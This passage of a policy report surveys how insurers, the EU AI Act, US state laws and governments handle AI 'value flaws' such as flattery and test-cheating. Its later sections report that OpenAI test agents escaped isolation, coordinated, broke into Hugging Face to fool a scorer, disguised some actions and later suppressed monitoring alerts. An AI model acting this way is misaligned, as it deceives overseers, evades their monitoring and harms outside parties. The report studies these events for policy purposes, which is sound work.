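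A California court had reached a different result a month earlier under a narrower law. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

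The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Soldiers need to know that a system will work when they call on it, and voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. Anthropic can reply that it knows how its models fail, and that a use can be lawful only because nobody has yet passed a law against it. The Americans whom the Pentagon might have surveilled had no part in the negotiation between the two.

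The government also put usefulness ahead of its objection. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging draft terms with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here". According to news reports that the California court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. Meanwhile xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the department expanded its use of xAI's model, which government reviewers considered too compliant, while excluding Anthropic as insufficiently compliant.

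### What insurers can demand

Liability insurance can give a company a financial reason to choose a better-behaved model. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim (these numbers are invented). An insurer would have to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover expected claims. For a better-behaved agent with a 0.5% chance, it could charge as little as $25,000, saving the company up to $75,000 a year. An insurer can also set conditions, such as requiring a person to approve large payments or an outside tester to examine each new version.

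Insurers have so far put much of their effort into excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some of its professional and management liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

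An insurance exclusion makes a buyer more cautious, because the buyer must pay for any harm itself. But a blanket exclusion gives the buyer no reason to choose a better-aligned model, since harm is uninsured whether the agent is honest or cheats. It may also leave victims with a claim against a company that can't pay.

Some insurers have begun selling cover for AI, which gives them a reason to distinguish between models. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy against losses from underperforming AI. It assesses a model before insuring it and might pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. This protects buyers if a model gets worse, but a model that has flattered people from the start may never fall below its baseline. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance with audits of AI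 agents against a published standard. Such an audit could detect value flaws directly, if the standard includes them and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

Buyers appear to screen for harm to themselves more than for harm to others, but the evidence is indirect. Survey respondents can choose only from the answers researchers offer, and some of those answers, such as privacy, cover both kinds of harm. A leak of medical records hurts patients first, but it also exposes the hospital to fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies rank privacy near the top partly because leaks can harm them too.

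A buyer may even profit from the flaw if nobody can make it pay for the harm. A sales chatbot that talks customers into warranties they don't need works well for the shop. The experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* suggest that a shop choosing its chatbot by sales alone could select for dishonesty without intending to.

Public buyers ought to behave differently, because they answer to the people their systems affect. The GSA's hesitation over Grok suggests that embarrassment can delay their purchases. But the Pentagon made control over Claude the deciding issue and relied on existing law alone to protect outsiders.

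## What do laws and regulators count as an acceptable flaw?

Almost no safety law requires a product to be harmless. Legislators ban a few kinds of behaviour outright and otherwise let companies sell imperfect systems if they meet certain conditions. The European Union (EU) mainly asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the answer depends on who makes that judgement. American states mainly require developers to disclose the risk, and leave courts to deal with the harm.

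| Rule | The question | Who answers first | Who can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Is the residual risk acceptable? | The provider | National authorities |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | Does the model meet the developer's own risk criteria? | The developer | The EU's AI Office |
| EU product liability | Was the product as safe as people are entitled to expect? | A court, after someone is hurt | Higher courts |
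| California's SB 53 | Did the developer publish its safety policy and follow it? | The developer | The state's attorney general, in court |

### Residual risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to design them out as far as technically feasible. The provider must control the risks it can't remove and give users the information they need. Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

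The phrase doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider usually does, because most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses can go on sale after the provider checks them internally. National authorities can later examine the paperwork and order changes.

Suppose a provider finds that its résumé-screening program rates women slightly lower than equally qualified men. Under the EU AI Act, the provider must narrow the gap as far as technically possible, warn employers about any gap that remains, and decide whether it is acceptable. Discrimination law still applies. The Act requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, but it doesn't specify what those thresholds should be.

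The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act was stricter. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the draft's approach to residual risk unworkable and urged legislators to let providers weigh costs against benefits.

The final Act confines Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider might therefore argue that Article 9 doesn't cover a flaw nobody knows how to train out. A strict regulator could reply that the flaw is still covered because a warning to users would reduce the risk.

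Article 9 doesn't cover most chatbots, because the Act classes systems as high-risk by their intended use, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Giving feedback on someone's restaurant plan isn't such a use, even if the chatbot praises a bad plan. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a court might not regard flattery learned from users' ratings as deliberate manipulation.

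### Criteria that developers write themselves

Separate rules cover the models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale, or "systemic," risks. They can show they have done so by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter.

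A developer that signs must define measurable levels of each risk in advance and justify which levels it considers acceptable. It must add a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before releasing the model. It must also tell the AI Office, part of the European Commission, why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited. A developer relying on that argument would have to describe the abilities that would undermine it.

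Developers choose how much risk to accept, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. They can later revise their criteria to accept more risk if they record the reasons and send the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET is therefore only partly right that fixing the criteria early stops developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch.

The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The requirement could fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 companies no credit for involving internal auditors.

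The code's appendices, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, list misalignment with human intent or values as a possible source of systemic risk, along with discriminatory bias and a tendency to deceive. But the code treats a flaw as a problem only because of what it might lead to. Every developer must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategic attempts to influence large populations or powerful people, so flattery in millions of unrelated conversations doesn't fit very well. A longer list of examples includes public mental health, so the AI Office could still ask about flattery.

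One provision lets a developer treat a model as a "safe reference" if it was on sale before the code came out, the developer knows it well, and the developer has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model is no more capable and no riskier than the reference, the developer needn't give outside evaluators free access to it. This saves effort on minor models, but it resembles Starr's assumption that whatever society has lived with must be acceptable.

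The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

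### Why the high-risk duties are late

Providers of hiring and credit systems were due to comply with Article 9 from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027. Makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

The EU had asked two standards bodies to specify how providers could comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Without standards, a provider would have had to guess what its national authority would accept.

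The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time. People rejected by automated hiring systems have the opposite complaint, that until the end of 2027 nobody has to decide under Article 9 whether those systems were acceptable.

### Paying for defects afterwards

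The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people hurt by a defective one, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court decides how much safety that is. The rules cover products that go on sale after December 8, 2026.

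The directive would cover a flaw in an AI's values only if it caused death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. If a flattering chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking their medication and they fell ill, they could have a claim. The directive doesn't cover lost money alone, so it wouldn't help someone who lost their savings on a restaurant the chatbot had praised, or a company whose coding agent rigged its tests. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap in banking, where JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses from an AI agent. Other laws or a contract might help in these cases.

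A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science. A developer that had described the flaw in its system card could hardly use this defence. But it would gain little by avoiding tests that might reveal the flaw, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer knew. Disclosure may also help the developer, since courts must consider a product's labelling and instructions when deciding how much safety people could expect. A contract can't exclude liability altogether.

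The directive also makes some cases easier for victims to win. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, and the victim shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume there is one unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a victim of a flattering chatbot couldn't win just by showing that the next version flattered less.

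Courts may struggle to judge whether an AI system's disposition is defective. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that the usual test suits products in a fixed condition, whereas AI products behave. The law sets standards of behaviour for people but not for products. An inspector can open a kettle and find the faulty wire, but a chatbot that encourages one dangerous plan in 10,000 may look fine in every conversation the court tests.

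National parliaments must also put the directive into their own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't sent its parliament a bill, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

A second proposal, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, is dead. The Commission formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, told the parliament that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Another supporter of new rules, Brando Benifei, discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies behind an AI system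 in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### What American states ask for

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9. The road safety agency NHTSA can force a recall when a car's software is dangerous, but no federal agency has the same general power over chatbots. California and New York have instead focused on requiring developers to publish what they do.

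California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a policy explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law specifies one value flaw that developers must report, which is a model deceiving them to get around their controls. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

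California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the law doesn't let the state stop a release because the risk is too high. A developer could meet the law's requirement to publish and follow a policy even if that policy were reckless.

The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

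California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, deals with more ordinary harm. It came nearer than any other law to regulating flattery, but its requirements cover warnings and emergencies. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users who might think otherwise that they are talking to a machine, and to maintain a procedure for conversations about suicide. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be children to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards designed to keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision.

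Lawsuits address some of the remaining flaws. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. California has also sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

### Federal attempts to override the states

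In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal those laws, but Congress could override them. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

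A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it offers more in exchange: a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Officials, rather than developers, could then make the final decision on acceptable risk before a release. Neither draft has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though a federal standard could follow.

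### Could a law set a permitted failure rate?

Aviation regulators allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that no major AI framework in the EU, the United States or China sets a similar limit. Legislators require risk to be acceptable without saying how much risk that is or how anyone could check it.

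Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the permitted failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. Engineers would then test whether the system meets the limit. For an automatic braking system, they would take images of pedestrians, add glare or scratches at random, and record how confident the network was in the wrong answer it rated most likely. By fitting a bell curve to those scores, they could estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the tests.

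The division of labour is the most attractive part, because it takes the value judgement away from the company selling the product. The testing is harder. Levy and Perl use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to work out how many samples a certificate needs. To be sure that the true failure rate is no more than $t$ above the observed one, with a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, a tester needs

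$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

For a limit of one failure in a billion and 99% confidence, the number of tests $n$ is about 2.3 billion billion, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests a second. A method suited to rare events would still need 4.6 billion tests without a failure. With that method, a limit of one in 1,000 is much more practical because it would need only about 4,600.

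The bell curve doesn't fully solve this. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores of language models reading text with typing errors often don't follow the curve, which undermines the formal guarantee. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is impressive for a system that fails 6% of the time, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the aviation limit.

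Some value flaws can be expressed as rates, at least roughly. Researchers have counted how often models abandon correct answers, side with someone in the wrong or cheat on a task. A regulator could set a limit on how often a chatbot gives up a correct medical answer under pressure, such as once in 1,000 tries. That would be much stricter than the 43% to 68% that Yang and colleagues found in small models.

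But the number depends heavily on what the regulator counts. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, models endorsed harmful actions 47% of the time, but that rate falls to about a tenth once unclear answers are counted. Someone also has to decide what the right answer was, which is easy for a drug dose but difficult for a family quarrel. Levy and Perl's method doesn't cover fairness, which they leave to separate rules.

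A more basic problem is that their method treats failures as random, like glare on a lens. Fable 5.2 cheated on one task about five times as often when nothing indicated that the task was part of a benchmark, so neither rate is useful as its overall failure rate. If a model can recognise the certification test, more samples will only measure more precisely how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

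Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because software certified under the aviation industry's main standard failed. This is consistent with the two 737 MAX crashes, because the MCAS flight-control software did what its specification required and the specification was bad. Certification can show that a system meets its specification but not that the specification is right, which is often the main question with a value flaw.

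Comparing AI systems with people is sometimes more workable. Britain's 2024 law on self-driving cars, for example, uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A similar rule could require a medical chatbot to be at least as willing as a competent doctor to disagree with a patient.

### Italy and ChatGPT

In an early case of a regulator finding a popular AI system unacceptable, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, that it didn't check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

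ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks later. OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data and a step where users confirm their age. None of this made ChatGPT much less likely to invent facts. The regulator had obtained better information and more control for users, and it tolerated the remaining inaccuracy. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

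The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after the suspension. Output then recovered, and more Italians began using tools that get around internet blocks. A national ban on a useful system may be easy to evade, and people who evade it lose the protection of the local rules.

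### Grok's sexualised images

Governments reacted faster when the harm was visible and the victims weren't users. Around the start of 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in ordinary photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations but left the service running. X first limited image generation to paying customers and then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. All three Asian governments restored access after receiving promises of better safeguards. Indonesia was the last to do so, on February 1.

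The users were misusing Grok, but its compliance was a flaw by almost everyone's standards, except perhaps xAI's. The three governments settled for safeguards on one kind of output. American officials had noticed that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests more broadly, but the governments didn't require xAI to correct this.

The EU's response lasted longer. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the amendments that delayed the high-risk duties also extended the AI Act's restrictions to intimate deepfakes made without consent and to AI-generated child abuse material. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026. Legislators found it much easier to agree to ban behaviour that nobody would defend than to agree on how much bias to allow in a hiring system.

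### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah took a more gradual approach with an AI system from Nolla Health. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, the system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

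If the system made a bad decision for one patient in 100, these checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance among the first 500. If it did so for one patient in 1,000, the chances would be about 10% and 39%. Finding no bad decisions in 500 cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 0.6%.

That may be good enough for acne cream, because the likely harm is small and a doctor can change the treatment. It would be a poor basis for prescribing opioids. Utah has limited both what the system can do and how often it may fail unnoticed, which makes the missing failure rate less important. A doctor may also notice a value flaw that a test of medical knowledge would miss, such as a habit of giving patients whatever they ask for. The doctor would need to see the conversation, not just the system's summary of it.

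### Too lenient or too strict?

Critics who find regulators too lenient can point to how often developers set their own limits. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is aligned enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not enough for society to benefit, as with Krueger's towel-folding robot. It suggests licensing, so that regulators could block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept. California and New York rely on publication instead, which changes what a developer gains or loses only if customers, courts or journalists act on it.

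The opposite criticism is that officials get the blame for harm from a product they allowed, but rarely for the benefits people lose when officials block one. A hiring system might be biased and still be fairer than the managers it would replace. If its provider can't show that the residual risk is acceptable, those managers continue to judge applicants. Article 9 doesn't tell the provider to compare the system with the managers, which is a good reason to want costs and benefits in the test.

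There is little evidence yet that such losses are large. Italy's suspension briefly disrupted people's work. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so they can't have blocked anything directly, although some companies may have held products back in anticipation. The harm from leniency is just as hard to measure, partly because nobody has to report how often a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions.

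For value flaws, the criticism that these AI laws are too lenient is the stronger one. A chatbot can flatter its users and a coding agent can cheat its owner without breaching any of them, unless the consequences are catastrophic or fall into a few listed categories. Banning every system that does so would be absurd, since that might leave none on sale. Utah's pilot suggests a middle course for small, reversible harms, in which regulators permit the system, have somebody independent check real cases, and relax the checks as the evidence improves. The EU's code goes part of the way by giving outside evaluators access to models, but not to the conversations in which users might be harmed.

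## Do serious incidents make people and governments less tolerant?

Most AI laws let developers decide how much risk to accept, and most customers tolerate flaws that don't hurt them. A serious incident might change both. One occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was a warning shot, an incident that shows a danger clearly while the damage is still limited. Researchers had argued for years about how people would respond to a warning shot.

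### Would people heed a warning?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued that if AI progresses gradually, systems with badly wrong goals should fail in noticeable ways well before they can cause a catastrophe. People would then have time to look for solutions, and "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that keep failing.

Carlsmith, who quotes this passage, agrees that early warnings are valuable, because weaker systems are worse at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch and are easier to correct. But Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough, partly because noticing a problem doesn't solve it. For example, penalising a model for lying or cheating may only teach it to hide the behaviour better.

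Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not the systems are better aligned, since a more capable system can better predict what its developers want to see. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught. People might then conclude that the earlier systems failed because they weren't intelligent enough, and that progress had fixed the problem.

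Finally, some developers may continue even when everyone knows about the danger, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or are more willing to take it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than 30 years later. Carlsmith acknowledges that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace. This difference matters because societies have tolerated harm from other technologies longest when it was slow and scattered.

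### When disasters change laws

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American responses to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A disaster could put a subject on the political agenda, but policy was more likely to change when an organised group already had proposals to promote. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for protection against earthquakes, for example, but no comparable group had done so for hurricanes.

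The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Nearly all of them were born outside the United States, because an American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. The scare still led Congress to tighten drug laws in 1962, using a bill that grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's long investigation of the industry, which had begun with drug prices. The law's best-known rule required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was that it wasn't safe. Legislators responding to a scare may pass whatever bill is ready, even if it doesn't quite fit the problem.

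They may also have little time to act. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public alarm about a problem fades once people realise what they would have to give up to solve it.

The break-in at Hugging Face met some of the conditions for change. It was sudden, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and members of Congress were already preparing AI bills. But nobody died, and most voters have no reason to use Hugging Face. Even after the first 737 MAX crash, regulators didn't ground the plane.

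### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had given them weaker safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated began communicating, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face but didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

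*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their task, but they believed an automatic scorer would check their method, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. This was a value flaw, because they were pursuing a passing score rather than an honest solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

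The agents mostly discussed tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one described it in its reasoning as "clearly unethical".

Garfinkel was right that problems would appear early. Developers had seen many milder examples of the flaw, reward hacking, before it harmed an outside company. Researchers had known about it for at least ten years, and OpenAI illustrated its account with the boat that drove in circles to collect points.

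But OpenAI's handling of the early signs supports Carlsmith. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected software. Those in charge of the repair didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI then failed to notice the attack for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). When Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

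The incident gives less support to Carlsmith's prediction that failures will become harder to see, since hundreds of capable agents left a huge record of what they did. But the agents were trying to hide their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of what it did, though only on a small scale. If later models do this better, investigators will have less reliable records.

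### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and quarantined the research model that had led the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

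OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so if that work cost $1 billion, monitoring would add about $200 million. By comparison, experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. Monitoring is a large, continuing cost that competitors may not pay, which makes it the best evidence that OpenAI became less tolerant of the flaw.

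Besides the break-in, OpenAI said it was slowing down because its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the company would have paused for the break-in alone.

OpenAI restricted its research more than its products. It kept working on products during the pause, and was selling GPT-5.6 Sol by late August despite the model's part in the attack. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since the agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a later test based on the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems.

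Monitoring and isolation limit what a flawed model can do but don't correct the flaw. OpenAI is also trying to correct the flaw by rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. Much of the trouble came from impossible tasks, so this addresses the cause more directly.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two later disclosures that the state cites against the company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

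It is also unclear how long the caution will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and that market pressure will help determine how much time developers give themselves. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, nevertheless considered the pause a good sign.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what had gone wrong. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

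The investigators found that the agents already had the test's answers when they attacked Hugging Face, contrary to the common belief that the attack was meant to steal them. Restricting access to the answers therefore wouldn't have stopped the agents.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to July 13, which left out the agents' later intrusion into its own systems, and the investigators didn't assess its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their findings, although they reported that they had disclosed any important removals. The investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

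American air crash investigators can investigate without an invitation and subpoena evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants for a thorough inquiry into an AI incident. Investigators would be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

### What governments did

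By early December, only OpenAI had actually restricted its systems because of the break-in. Governments had mostly produced proposals, requests and promises.

| Response | Did the break-in cause it? | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Partly | Stopped some training for two weeks and the largest run for longer |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Mostly | Lets staff stop suspicious activity sooner |
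| METR's investigation | Yes | Gave the public more information |
| White House reviews of new models | No, the president ordered them in June | Voluntary reviews |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least partly | None, because Congress hasn't passed it |
| Companies' accord after a White House meeting | Unclear | Promises |
| California's lawsuit | Yes | None, because no court has ruled |
| Paris Call | Unclear | Promises |
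| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Unclear | A request for a global framework |

The order behind the White House reviews predates OpenAI's admission, so the reviews were not a response to it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported the order in early June, and officials discussed the plan with developers on August 4, two weeks after the admission. The order ruled out any compulsory licence for new models. According to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the government also kept the details of the reviews secret.

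In Congress, the most direct response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

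Such a power would be a real restriction, but it might not have applied to the break-in. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the model that led them was unreleased. As with thalidomide, the law that follows a serious incident may address a somewhat different problem. Some of the groundwork also came before the break-in. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that in late June Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents.

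Other proposals soon followed. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a second kill switch bill, a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. OpenAI also asked for national safety rules, according to Semafor. Politicians couldn't agree on any one proposal.

President Trump also opposed new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he had dismissed the danger as a "hoax", and that no bill seemed to have enough support. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The argument about China is Carlsmith's third reason for doubt, applied to countries instead of companies. Two weeks later, AI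 executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

### California's lawsuit

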